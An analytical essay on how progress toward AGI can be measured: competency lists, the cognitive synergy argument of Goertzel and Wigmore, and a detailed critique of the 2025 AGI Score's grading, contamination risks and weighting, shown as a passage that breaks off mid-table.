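A defender of competency lists can reply that learning is itself a competency, so testers can list and test it like any other. The roadmap's video-game scenario already does this to some extent. Chollet writes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks, and learning many unfamiliar games at least comes close to that.

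Learning is an odd item to put next to planning or counting, because it's also how a system comes to plan or count. One test of learning, worth a fourteenth of the total, wouldn't measure whether a system could learn new social skills or new movements. A better design might test learning separately in each area. For planning, a tester could measure how well the system plans now, then introduce an unfamiliar kind of planning problem and count how many examples the system needs to become good at it. Two systems that plan equally well at first but learn at very different speeds would then get different results.

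A test of how well a system solves unfamiliar problems would be difficult to keep valid. The tester would need to know what was in the system's training data to tell whether a problem was unfamiliar to it. Once developers know what kind of new problem to expect, they can also generate millions of similar ones and train the system on them, so performance on "new" problems becomes another trained skill.

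Even an honest test would cover only a limited number of problems, so a system could learn everything the tester tried and fail on the next thing. No finite test could prove that a system can learn any task, including the tests people use on one another. Chollet also argues that general intelligence is a matter of degree, within some range of tasks, rather than a property that a system either has or lacks. Human intelligence has a limited range too. For instance, people are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. If general intelligence comes in degrees, it makes no sense to ask for a necessary and sufficient list until somebody has chosen a range of tasks and a cut-off.

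### How an imperfect list can still provide evidence

A competency score can be useful evidence of general intelligence even if a high score is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, if general systems are more likely to get a high score than narrow ones are. Fever is useful evidence of flu for the same reason. Some people with flu don't have a fever, and many people with a fever have something else, but doctors still take temperatures because fever is more common among people with flu than among people without it.

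The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely. Suppose a new system is one of two things. Either it's on a general path, meaning that its developers could extend its design to the rest of the list without starting again, or it's a bundle of narrow programs. Before testing, an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it's on a general path. The system then covers half the list. If general systems do this with probability 0.6 and narrow bundles with probability 0.5, Bayes' theorem gives

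(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23 percent.

The observer has learned almost nothing. But if narrow bundles cover half the list with probability 0.06, the result is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.06) = 0.12 / 0.168, or about 71 percent.

The system and its score of 50 percent are the same in both cases. All that has changed is how easily a narrow bundle could have got the score. A failure to cover half the list is evidence too, as this table shows:

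| Chance that a narrow bundle covers half the list | Chance of a general path if the system covers half | Chance of a general path if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 percent | 17 percent |
| 0.06 | 71 percent | 10 percent |

The starting estimate also matters. An observer who began at 5 percent would reach only 34 percent in the more favorable case.

These numbers are invented, but they help explain which test features are useful. Unseen tasks, broad task families, and requiring success in several scenarios make it harder for a narrow bundle to succeed, while letting developers pick the seven easiest areas and prepare for known tasks makes it easier. Items also differ in how much evidence they provide. Success at smelling is hardly evidence of general intelligence, because a team can fit a chemical sensor to almost any robot and a general system might have no sense of smell. Success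 at forming new concepts is much stronger evidence. A coverage score that gives both the same weight does not reflect this difference.

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up. If general systems were 1.4 times as likely as narrow bundles to succeed in each of seven areas, and the results were independent, a general system would be 1.4^7, or about 10.5, times as likely to succeed in all seven. That is roughly as strong as the favorable case above. But the results are unlikely to be independent if a single decision explains them all, such as a company's decision to write a program for each area on the list. The seventh success would then add very little evidence to the first.

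Nobody can yet estimate how often general AI systems would cover half of a competency list, because there is no agreed example of such a system to test. It is easier to investigate how often bundles of narrow programs would do so. Before publishing a test, its designers could pay a team of engineers to try to beat it with a set of narrow programs and a switch that chooses between them. If the team covered half the list in a few months, a score of 50 percent on that test would be very weak evidence of generality.

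## Can tests detect partial progress if abilities depend on one another?

A test can overstate the progress of a bundle of narrow programs, but it can also understate the progress of a team that has built most of a general system. The team might have almost nothing to show because the parts it has built don't work well without the missing ones. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest that AGI projects may normally be in this position, and that tests of partial progress will therefore tend to give the wrong systems higher scores.

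### Why a halfway test is harder to agree on

Researchers disagree about the best final test for AGI, but they can easily name candidates. A system could convince judges in a text chat that it is human, do the same over video, or graduate from university under the same grading as other students. Goertzel and Wigmore say that researchers broadly accept such goals as sensible. However, nobody has an equally acceptable test for being 25, 50 or 75 percent of the way there. Goertzel had drawn the same contrast in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), and he drew it again in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field, where he called measures of partial progress "controversial and problematic".

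The essay lists four candidates for a halfway test: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, understanding stories, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game. For each one, some researchers believe only a system well on its way to AGI could pass, while others believe a specialized program could. Goertzel and Wigmore think the only way to settle this is for many people to try hard for a long time to pass the test with narrow methods.

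A reader of the essay suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text, as a test. Goertzel replied that the easiest way to make small gains was to tweak the statistics in existing compressors, which had little to do with AGI. He thought a humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do extremely well, but he didn't see how the contest could measure progress between those two.

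### What happens when components are missing

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation starts from cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level AGI depends on several components working together. Goertzel later described the idea more fully in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). A mind has different kinds of memory, such as memory for facts and memory for skills, and each has its own process for producing knowledge. Each process can run into a combinatorial explosion, where the possibilities multiply too fast to search. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) describes synergy as these processes helping each other when they get stuck. For instance, a robot looking for coffee filters could plan a search of every container in the house and never finish. If it remembers other kitchens, it can start with the cupboard above the coffee machine.

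Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the hypothesis with ten critical components. In their example, a system with all ten has human-level intelligence, one with eight is "dramatically impaired", and one with six or seven might be able to do hardly anything. They stress that the numbers are only an illustration, and they know of no theorist who has drawn up a definitive list of ten. They expect many routes to AGI, some with fewer components, but they claim that each route has this pattern.

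These components are parts of a system's design, whereas the items on a competency list are abilities that testers can observe. One component might contribute to many abilities. If abilities follow the same pattern, a system with half of them can do much less than half of what people do, and a coverage score would overstate its progress.

### A model with three areas per task

A toy model gives a sense of how large the effect could be. It uses the 14 competency areas from the 2012 roadmap and makes three assumptions:

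- Every real task needs exactly three areas.
- All 364 possible combinations of three areas are equally common.
- A system can do a task if it covers all three areas, and otherwise fails.

A system that covers *n* areas can then do this share of all tasks:

*n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) / (14 × 13 × 12)

For seven areas, this is 210 / 2,184, or about 10 percent. The table compares this with three variants of the model.

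| Areas covered | Tasks need one area | Tasks need three areas | Tasks need five areas | Tasks need three areas, but any two will do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 1% | 0% | 18% |
| 7 | 50% | 10% | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | 71% | 33% | 13% | 82% |
| 12 | 86% | 60% | 40% | 97% |
| 13 | 93% | 79% | 64% | 100% |

If each task needs only one area, the coverage score is also the share of tasks the system can do. If each task needs three, a system with half of the areas can do about a tenth of the tasks, and it needs 12 of the 14 areas to do more than half. Later areas add more than earlier ones because there are more areas to combine them with. The fifth area makes six new combinations possible, and the fourteenth adds 78. If coverage rose at a constant rate, the system's usefulness would rise slowly at first and then quickly.

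Three areas per task may be too few for some work. The coffee test alone involves perception, movement, planning, communication and social interaction. Adams and colleagues also thought their scenarios might give too little attention to skills that need a lot of integration, such as complex rescues, shopping in a physical store, and skilled assistance to people. Suppose there are ten components, as in Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration, and each task needs five. A system with eight components can then do 22 percent of tasks, one with seven can do 8 percent, and one with six can do 2 percent. Tasks that need several abilities at once are therefore enough to produce something close to the pattern Goertzel and Wigmore describe.

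The other two assumptions probably make the model too pessimistic. Real tasks don't use all combinations of areas equally. Suppose half of all tasks draw only on the seven areas that a particular system covers, and the other half draw evenly on all 14. The system can then do about 55 percent of tasks, instead of 10 percent. Abilities can also substitute for one another, as when Deep Blue used search in place of most of what a human player does. If any two of a task's three areas are enough, a system with half of the areas can do half of the tasks, as the last column shows.

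The model also ignores coordination. If a system's abilities don't combine well, the true figures will be lower than those in the table.

### Why narrow programs might win the halfway tests

Synergy by itself would only make unfinished general systems look bad. To conclude that tests reward the wrong systems, Goertzel and Wigmore add a stronger assumption, which they call tricky cognitive synergy. ("Tricky" is their word for a property of a system that small changes in its construction can create or destroy.) They suppose that for any given task, there is some system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six would. The argument then goes:

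1. A general system needs many components working together.
2. With several of them missing, it performs poorly.
3. For any task a tester might choose, a simple specialized program performs better than the incomplete general system.
4. So the specialized program wins every test of partial progress, although it isn't progress toward AGI.

The third step depends on parts being harder to build when they have to cooperate. A component of a general system must handle requests from many other components as well as its own problems, so it will probably be more complicated than a program that works alone. Goertzel and Wigmore report that in OpenCog, an AGI project they worked on, fitting a process into the larger system usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone.

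In the three-area model, seven areas make 35 kinds of task possible. A rival team could do the same tasks by writing 35 specialized programs. Suppose each program costs one unit and each general-purpose area costs ten. At seven areas, the general team has spent 70 units, compared with the rival's 35. At nine areas, the costs are nearly level, at 90 and 84. At ten, the general team has spent 100 units on results that would cost its rival 120, and at 14 it has spent 140 on results that would cost 364. Comparing the teams at seven areas, halfway to 14, would therefore favor the rival, even though its approach would cost more than twice as much by the end.

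In this version, the narrow team's advantage is temporary and depends on how much work an area takes relative to a program. If an area took only as much work as two programs, the general team would already be ahead at six areas. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they haven't proved anything, and their only evidence about the relative amount of work is their impression of one project.

They conclude that AGI developers shouldn't worry too much about producing impressive intermediate results, because two-thirds of an AGI system may be of little use, just as two-thirds of a human brain may be. This is convenient for AGI developers to believe, and they anticipate that suspicion, saying they would love to have a rigorous test to show skeptics and funders. But even if they are right, poor results are not evidence that a project is on the right path, since a hopeless project would have poor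 results too.

### Would a broader test help?

Goertzel posted parts of an email discussion beneath the essay. In it, Russell Wallace gave a simpler explanation for the difficulty, which is that AGI is meant to be general. A single test reveals little about what else a system can do, so he thought a compound test of many different tasks was the only even somewhat reliable measure. Another participant, Tim Tyler, suggested generating the tests by machine. Goertzel answered that there are various ways to weight the tests and that different systems will score highest under different weights. If one system does 80 percent of language tasks and 20 percent of physical tasks, and another does the reverse, the first scores higher whenever language gets more than half the weight.

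This is a problem for anyone who wants to rank systems, but less of one for Wallace's point. A system that does well on both kinds of task will score higher than one that does badly on both, whatever the weights.

Goertzel's other objection is more serious. He said that if testers just average performance on narrow tasks, an AGI won't outperform a "grab-bag of specialized programs" until it is rather advanced. Wallace's test would require a bigger and more expensive grab-bag, but wouldn't rule one out.

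Richard Loosemore, who had made similar arguments about complex systems, proposed looking at how a system acquired a skill. He would be interested in a claim that a robot could pass the coffee test only if the same robot had a history of learning skills up to and including that one. Goertzel thought this was sensible but still possible to cheat. A developer could program in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually, so that it appeared to learn. An inspector with access to the code and training records might catch this, but then the test would no longer depend only on the system's behavior.

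Goertzel saw promise in giving systems a wide variety of tasks that nobody had announced in advance and watching them learn. In the three-area model, suppose a test consists of 20 kinds of task drawn at random from the 364. If the testers announce them, a narrow team can write 20 programs and pass everything, while a general system with seven areas passes about two. If the testers keep them secret, the narrow team's 20 programs will match only about one of the tasks on average, and the general system still passes about two. Secrecy therefore removes the narrow team's advantage, but the general system's score remains so low that the test could still fail to distinguish a promising unfinished system from a poor one.

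Goertzel predicted that most AGI programs would perform very poorly on a test of unseen tasks until they reached a critical level of completeness. Their capabilities would then jump, and improve steadily after that. If so, scores on such a test would be little help in predicting the jump.

Another commenter, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, said psychologists can reliably measure that a patient with a brain injury has trouble planning. But planning depends on many processes, so they often can't tell which of them the injury has damaged. Simpler tasks would locate the damage more precisely, but they are also the easiest for narrow programs. A test designer probably needs complex tasks to show whether the abilities work together, and simple ones to find out which ability is missing when they don't.

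### Can Goertzel's two positions be reconciled?

Goertzel and Wigmore published their essay in June 2011. Less than a year later, a roadmap Goertzel co-wrote tied claims of progress to 25, 50 and 90 percent of a competency list. The roadmap's scenarios include all four of the essay's examples of disputed tests. The roadmap calls the coffee test "extremely difficult to cheat", whereas the essay uses it as an example of a test that many researchers suspect someone could game.

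The conflict between the essay and the roadmap is partly only apparent. The essay doubts that partial progress can be measured objectively without relying on a theory of AGI, and the roadmap doesn't claim to provide such a measure. The roadmap also calls for good performance on diverse tasks in several scenarios, which is much harder to fake than success on one task. Twelve people with different approaches wrote the roadmap, so it may not express Goertzel's own view on every point.

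The lower marks are harder to reconcile with the essay. If tricky synergy is real, an unfinished general system would score poorly even in the areas its developers had worked on. It might stay below 25 percent for years and then quickly pass 50 and 90 percent. The systems that reached 25 percent early would mostly be bundles of narrow programs. Someone who accepts the essay's hypothesis therefore has little reason to regard 25 percent as interesting progress, though they can take a score of 90 percent on a well-designed test seriously.

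### What language models show

In 2011 no system was broad enough to test these ideas on, but language models now are. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 zero points in four of their ten domains: reasoning about new problems, storing long-term memories, visual processing and auditory processing. A zero doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had no trace of the ability. Still, under the simple version of the synergy hypothesis, a system missing four of the ten abilities should have been nearly useless.

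In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) credits GPT-4 and similar models with many capabilities of "clear economic and human value", including quite a few that experts had expected only from systems with human-level competence overall. So a system that lacks several major abilities can still do many useful things.

The toy model suggests why. Much valuable work consists of reading and writing text, so it relies heavily on abilities that language models have. People also supply abilities that a language model lacks, so together they cover more areas than the language model does alone. For example, a lawyer supplies memory by pasting last month's correspondence into a chat, and an engineer supplies vision by describing a broken pump.

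Language models are also hard to reconcile with the tricky form of the hypothesis, which says that a simpler specialized system will win at every task. A specialized chess program does still beat a language model at chess. But engineers used to build separate programs to translate, summarize and answer questions, and by 2023 one language model could do all three well.

Goertzel replies that language models are "closed-scope" AI, not incomplete general systems. Their scope is a subset of the tasks people have written about on the internet, which is broader than any one person's knowledge, so the models don't look narrow. But he argues that they can't generalize to situations very unlike those in that material, and that improving them step by step is not a practical route to human-level AGI. He also accepts what he calls the core AGI hypothesis, that building broad systems that generalize well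 is fundamentally different from building narrower ones.

Goertzel may be right about the route to AGI, but his reply makes the synergy hypothesis much harder to test. If a useful but incomplete system doesn't count as an unfinished AGI, it's unclear what would. Observers might be able to identify one only after its developers had finished it. Goertzel also accepts that a language model with a somewhat better grasp of reality and suitable connections to the world could come quite close to human capability by Nilsson's employment standard, which the roadmap took as its goal. So a closed-scope system could get near the roadmap's goal without making progress in Goertzel's sense.

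The record is still consistent with a weaker claim, that a missing ability can hold a system back on every task that needs it, however strong the system is elsewhere. Zhong and colleagues studied combinations of abilities in language models in *Law of the Weakest Link* (2024). *GUIDE* (2025), a paper on automated feedback for research ideas, summarizes their result as showing that a model's weakest individual capability limits how well it does on tasks that combine several. This supports the toy model's assumption that strength in one area doesn't fully make up for weakness in another. But a limit on combined tasks is much less drastic than the collapse Goertzel and Wigmore described, and the finding concerns the models of 2024.

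Goertzel also warned in 2011 that verbal analogy problems predict many useful abilities in people but not in AI programs, and this point has held up fairly well. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compared more than 80 models on 37 benchmarks and found that some abilities that people expect to be correlated in humans were uncorrelated in the models. The study included few very large models, so its findings may not apply to the most capable ones.

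### Testing every area at a low level

The essay treats an unfinished system as one with missing components, but a system can also be unfinished because all its components are present but weak. A three-year-old can perceive, remember, plan, talk, and get along with others to some extent, and combine these abilities to fetch a toy from another room. If synergy matters, this kind of partial progress should be easier to observe than adult-level performance in half of the areas and no ability in the rest.

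Rohrer, in *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, recommends tests that could detect partial progress. He argues that researchers have too often aimed for human-level performance on a narrower range of tasks, when they should keep the range broad and raise performance gradually, as evolution did with animal intelligence. A good benchmark would give meaningful results for both primitive and advanced systems. A pass-or-fail test can't do this, but testers could compare systems with people of different ages, and perhaps with other species.

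Rohrer doesn't show that a broad but weak system would beat a set of specialized programs on such a test, so Goertzel and Wigmore's worry still applies if developers know the tasks in advance. But his approach would detect progress that a coverage score can miss. If the cut-off for every area is an average adult's performance, a system that advances from a one-year-old's level to a three-year-old's in all 14 areas scores 0 percent both before and after.

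## How does the 2025 AGI Score produce a percentage?

The 2012 roadmap never became a finished test, but in October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues published a paper with tasks, pass marks for many of them, and results for two language models. They revised it that December. The paper's 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

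The 2025 AGI Score's standard for AGI is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of domains is supposed to capture versatility (breadth), and the pass marks within each domain are supposed to capture proficiency (depth).

### From ten domains to 100 points

A grader produces an AGI Score in four steps:

1. Take the ten domains, which are worth ten points each.
2. Split each domain into narrower abilities. There are 47 in all, and each has a fixed value of between one and six points.
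3. For each ability, compare the system's performance with a description of the task, some example questions and, in many cases, a pass mark, and award points.
4. Add up the points. Because there are 100 available, the sum is also the percentage.

The authors gave the domains equal weight because they didn't want to assume which abilities matter most in a machine. These are the results they published:

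| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Recognizing letters, comprehension, writing, English usage | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
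| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from one session to another | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 | 6 |
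| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

The first version of the paper scored GPT-5 at 58 percent, and one sentence in the discussion section still used that figure after the summary had changed to 57. The ten domain scores add up to 57, so the change probably corrected a mistake in the total rather than reflecting a regrading of the model. The authors don't seem to have explained the change.

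### How a system earns points

The rule for awarding points varies from one ability to another.

| Ability | Points available | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 2 | One point for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology; two points for any two of them |
| Algebra | 2 | One point for the level of the SAT, a US college admissions test; another for the level of a mathematics competition |
| Perception of images and video | 4 | Two points for proficiency at one of five tasks; four points for all five |
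| Avoiding hallucinations | 4 | Four points if the system makes up answers to fewer than 5 percent of a set of factual questions |
| Reading speed | 1 | One point for being at least as fast as the average well-educated adult |

A system can therefore get full marks in science without knowing any chemistry. The authors say they want to test for appreciable knowledge of science, not knowledge of every subject. In perception, by contrast, a system that does four of the five tasks well gets the same two points as a system that does only one well.

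Because most of the scoring rules work in steps, a system can improve a great deal without gaining a point. If a developer cut a model's hallucination rate from 40 percent to 10 percent, users would notice, but the model's AGI Score would stay the same. A further cut from 10 percent to 4 percent would add four points.

Hendrycks and colleagues often name a dataset for the grader to use, but they want the grader to judge whether the system can do the task itself. They say they usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This is sensible because a model could get below the hallucination test's 5 percent limit by answering "I don't know" to every question, which would not demonstrate precise recall.

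In practice, doing well on a dataset or exam is often enough to earn points. For example, a system earns both arithmetic points if it scores above 95 percent on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, and passes checks for memorization.

"A Definition of AGI" uses task descriptions instead of a fixed dataset so that graders can always use the best tests available. This should help the definition last, since developers can make a particular dataset obsolete within a year or two. But changing the tests also makes scores from different years harder to compare. If graders used harder tests in 2027 than in 2025, part of any difference between the scores would come from the tests.

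The grader also has to apply different rules about tools depending on the question. A system may search the internet to answer questions on current affairs, such as who the president of the United States is, but not for questions about common sense or tests of its memory.

### Reasoning: 0 points and 7 points

GPT-5's largest gain over GPT-4 came in on-the-spot reasoning, which has five parts.

| Ability | Available | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Standard |
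|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 0 | 2 | 86 percent on a public set of logic puzzles |
| Induction | 4 | 0 | 2 | At least the 50th percentile of people on pattern puzzles for some points, and at least the 90th for all of them |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 0 | 2 | Human-level accuracy on two public tests about what characters know and believe |
| Planning | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90 percent on two public sets of planning problems |
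| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fewer than 15 errors on a card-sorting test |

The zeros don't show how close GPT-4 came to these standards. A model that solved 80 percent of the logic puzzles would get the same zero for deduction as one that solved 20 percent.

For induction, the grader uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a person picks the missing piece of a pattern in a grid of shapes. The authors keep two sets of these puzzles private and present each set once in pictures and once in words. In each format, a system gets no points below the 50th percentile of human results, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above.

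GPT-5 got two of the four points. It could have earned both in one format and none in the other, or one in each. The first result might mean that the model reasons well but has trouble seeing the shapes, while the second would suggest that its reasoning is only fairly good. The results table gives only the total, so readers can't tell which of these weaknesses GPT-5 has.

The adaptation task uses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The test-taker sorts cards without knowing the rule and learns only whether each choice was right. After they find the rule, it changes without warning, and they have to notice and look for a new one. GPT-5 didn't earn the one point for this task. Hendrycks and colleagues connect the task to ARC-AGI-3. Someone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence might think that discovering an unstated rule from feedback deserves more than one point out of 100, although the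 ten points for memory storage also reward a kind of learning.

### Long-term memory storage: 0 points and 0 points

To test memory storage, a grader gives the system some new information, ends the session, and asks about it in a later one. The ten points cover three kinds of memory:

- **Associations (4 points).** The system links names to faces or voices, remembers a user's preferences and corrections, and carries out a procedure that somebody taught it earlier. In one example, a user mentions a new body weight. A week later, the system should use that weight to calculate the user's body mass index without a reminder.
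- **Meaning (3 points).** The system recalls the main points of a 3,000-word story, a film, or its past conversations with a user.
- **Exact recall (3 points).** The system reproduces a limerick or phone number, most of a list of 10 to 20 words, or a diagram.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 got no points for any of these. Training determines a language model's internal settings, and conversations don't change them. If a user explains a new filing system on Monday, the model will know nothing about it on Wednesday unless other software saves the explanation and adds it to Wednesday's prompt. The paper describes external search and very long prompts as workarounds for missing memory, and its rules for this domain prohibit external tools. One critic of the paper thought the zero was unsurprising under these rules.

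Most of the examples specify a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences" between the two sessions, which is ambiguous for an AI. A person has a fairly predictable amount of experience in two days, but a chatbot might hold millions of conversations in that time or none, so the grader would have to decide what counts as equivalent. This ambiguity made no difference for GPT-5, but it could matter a lot for the first model that remembers something for a while and then forgets it.

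### Where the 30-point gain came from

Vision and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate GPT-5 from GPT-4. GPT-4 scored zero in both because it was assessed as unable to process images or sound. GPT-5's two extra points for working memory also came from tasks that use images or combine several kinds of input. So 12 of the 30 points came from tasks that required more than text.

Another 17 points came from reasoning (seven), mathematics (six), and reading and writing (four). One of the reading and writing points was for tasks such as counting the r's in "raspberry", and GPT-5 earned it while GPT-4 did not. GPT-4 had trouble with the letters inside words because a language model reads text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. The last of the 30 points was for culture.

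A system that can't see loses at least 16 points, because it misses ten for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for pattern puzzles in pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities they list depend on one another, as when understanding a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. A developer can therefore raise a model's results in several domains by adding one ability.

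GPT-5 gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. In retrieval, both models got four of the six points for fluency, which involves tasks such as listing uses for a pencil, and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations. The example questions for hallucinations include ones about Dan Hendrycks's birthday and Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never happened. In speed, both got three points, for reading, writing and simple arithmetic. GPT-5 can think for a long time before it answers, which counts against it, so a change that helps a model reason can also lower its speed score.

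These three domains, where two and a half years of development had not changed the score, contain 23 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lacked. Its progress was concentrated in areas where GPT-4 had been weak but trainable.

### What 100 percent stands for

Hendrycks and colleagues explain in their limitations section that a score of 100 percent describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough. A typical graduate would fall well short of 100. Todd's newsletter essay *Do we already have AGI?* says that 100 percent represents the human level, which is a natural way to read a definition that mentions a well-educated adult.

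To get full marks, someone would need to:

- show proficiency in at least two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, where the suggested standard is the top grade in Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit
- solve algebra and geometry problems from mathematics competitions, and do multivariable calculus
- reach the 90th percentile on pattern puzzles in both words and pictures
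- judge rhythms and notice what is wrong with a piece of music
- generate diagrams and short, realistic videos

By definition, only about one person in ten reaches the 90th percentile, even before the other requirements apply. According to the paper, a top AP grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among exam takers, who are already a selected group. Many lawyers and doctors have forgotten any calculus they learned.

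People need equipment to produce a video, and the authors recognize that people often use tools to generate complicated images too. They include image generation because they think that turning abstract ideas into new images is an important part of general intelligence today. Including it makes the comparison with humans less exact.

The paper gives AGI Scores for two models but none for people, so nobody knows what an average graduate would get. It might be 70 or 85. If it were 75, GPT-5's score of 57 would be about three-quarters of that. The graduate would also have a very different profile from GPT-5's, with many more points for memory storage and perhaps fewer for mathematics.

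### What the score leaves out

The AGI Score excludes physical skill, so its closest measure of movement is one point for using a virtual mouse quickly. The 2012 roadmap had separate areas for social interaction, emotion and motivation, but the 2025 list has no domain for any of them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that social skills appear throughout their list, with empathy under common sense, reading facial expressions under vision, and theory of mind under reasoning. The 2025 list has no obvious counterpart for motivation.

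The examples are all in English, and the ones about culture center on the United States. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges both limits and suggests that other researchers adapt the tasks to different languages and cultures.

Hendrycks and colleagues keep the score separate from forecasts of automation by defining several other kinds of AI that they think could arrive before or after AGI. "Replacement AI" does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people do. "Recursive AI" can carry out the whole process of AI research and development by itself. A system could score 100 percent and still be too expensive to replace many workers, or score much lower and be extremely good at the tasks one industry needs.

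### Do the example questions test what they should?

Some of the example questions are too easy to answer without the ability they are supposed to test. A system earns one point in working memory for watching a video of up to three hours and answering questions about it. The four examples use well-known films, and one question is whether a dwarf in *Avengers: Infinity War* is taller than Rocket Raccoon and taller than Thor.

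A reader of the paper put these questions to a DeepSeek language model, which had to answer from memory without seeing the films. It got the *Avengers* question right in two attempts out of three, whereas random guessing would get both halves right only a quarter of the time. It failed a question about *Wicked* all three times. It first mistook which *Star Wars* film another question was about, and corrected its answer after the reader clarified. On the last question, it named the right character but the wrong animal. The reader concluded that a model with no vision could score quite well.

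That conclusion goes a little too far. The experiment was tiny, and the model failed about half of the questions. Hendrycks and colleagues also deny the point to any system that can't process the film, which rules out a blind model however well it guesses. They warn, too, that solving their examples doesn't amount to solving the task, because the examples aren't exhaustive.

The objection is stronger for a model that can process the film but doesn't need to. Its training data might include a dozen plot summaries, so a grader couldn't tell from a correct answer whether the model had followed what was on the screen. The grader could instead use a new film, or ask the questions both with and without the film. If a model got 90 percent with the film and 60 percent without it, watching would explain only 30 of the 90 points.

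### Could the models have seen the answers?

The same reader complained that many of the example questions came from sample AP exams about ten years old and had very likely appeared in training data many times. Such contamination is common in AI testing. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, Stanford computer scientist Amelia Hardy says it is hard to know whether tests of AGI measure what people care about. The article cites as an example OpenAI's o3, an earlier model that answered more than a quarter of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had helped pay for the collection and had access to the test data while developing o3, which may partly explain the result.

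Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very similar or identical to the tests, so they advise graders to rephrase questions or use new ones of the same kind. In one of their arithmetic examples, a girl has 22 green pens, 10 yellow pens, and several bags of others, for a total of 98. If a grader changed 22 to 25, the correct answer would be 101, and a model that still answered 98 would probably be repeating something it had seen.

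Most of the exams and datasets that the paper accepts as sufficient count only if the system passes checks of this kind, but the paper does not appear to report the results of any such checks on GPT-4 or GPT-5.

Contamination could affect a fairly large part of the score. A model can earn full marks for seven abilities, worth 14 points in total, with good enough results on published exams or datasets, subject to those checks: science, social science, history, arithmetic, algebra, geometry and deduction. GPT-5 earned all 14 points, and GPT-4 earned nine. The AGI Score also uses public datasets for other abilities, including planning and speech recognition. Nobody seems to have established how many of the points, if any, come from memorized answers. The private pattern puzzles are better protected, and contamination can't have inflated any of the zeros.

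### Would another grader arrive at 57?

Hendrycks and colleagues say their task descriptions vary in precision but should be clear enough for people to grade AI systems themselves. They accept that graders may produce different scores, and they let readers decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable.

Roughly half of the 100 points come with a numerical pass mark for at least part of the task. For the rest, a grader has to decide, for example, whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, a generated picture is good enough, or a model proofreads a long document well. At least 20 of GPT-5's 57 points are of this second kind. Many of them are hardly in doubt, since GPT-5 can clearly write faster than a person, but others depend more on taste. Two graders who disagreed about the voice and the pictures could easily end up three or four points apart. That difference is small compared with the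 30-point gap between the two models, but it could matter in ranking two similar models.

Researchers usually measure how much graders differ by having several people score the same system independently and comparing their results for each ability. There doesn't appear to be any published study of this kind for the AGI Score, or any independent regrading of GPT-4 or GPT-5.

There don't appear to be any AGI Scores for the models of 2026. The 57 percent score is for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so it shouldn't be quoted as the current state of AI. Newer models may have gained points for vision, adaptation or avoiding hallucinations, but somebody would have to grade them on all 47 abilities to find out. If the graders used newer tests, they should also grade GPT-5 on them, so that readers could separate progress in the models from changes in the tests.

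## How much does the percentage depend on cut-offs, weights and averaging?

Even if every grader gave GPT-5 the same marks, someone would still have to choose how to combine them into one number. Hendrycks and colleagues add them up and acknowledge that their weighting is only one of many possible.

GPT-5 got 100% of the points in reading and writing, 100% in mathematics, 90% in general knowledge, 70% in on-the-spot reasoning and 60% in auditory processing. It got 40% each in working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing, 30% in speed, and 0% in memory storage. The calculations below keep these results fixed and change one choice at a time.

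### Moving the cut-off

The 2012 roadmap did not set a cut-off for good performance. This table counts the domains in which each model reaches various cut-offs, then applies the roadmap's marks of 25, 50 and 90 percent to GPT-5. It does not use the roadmap's list or scenarios.

| Cut-off in each domain | GPT-4's coverage | GPT-5's coverage | Claim for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent | Almost there |
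| 40 percent | 40 percent | 80 percent | Very substantial progress |
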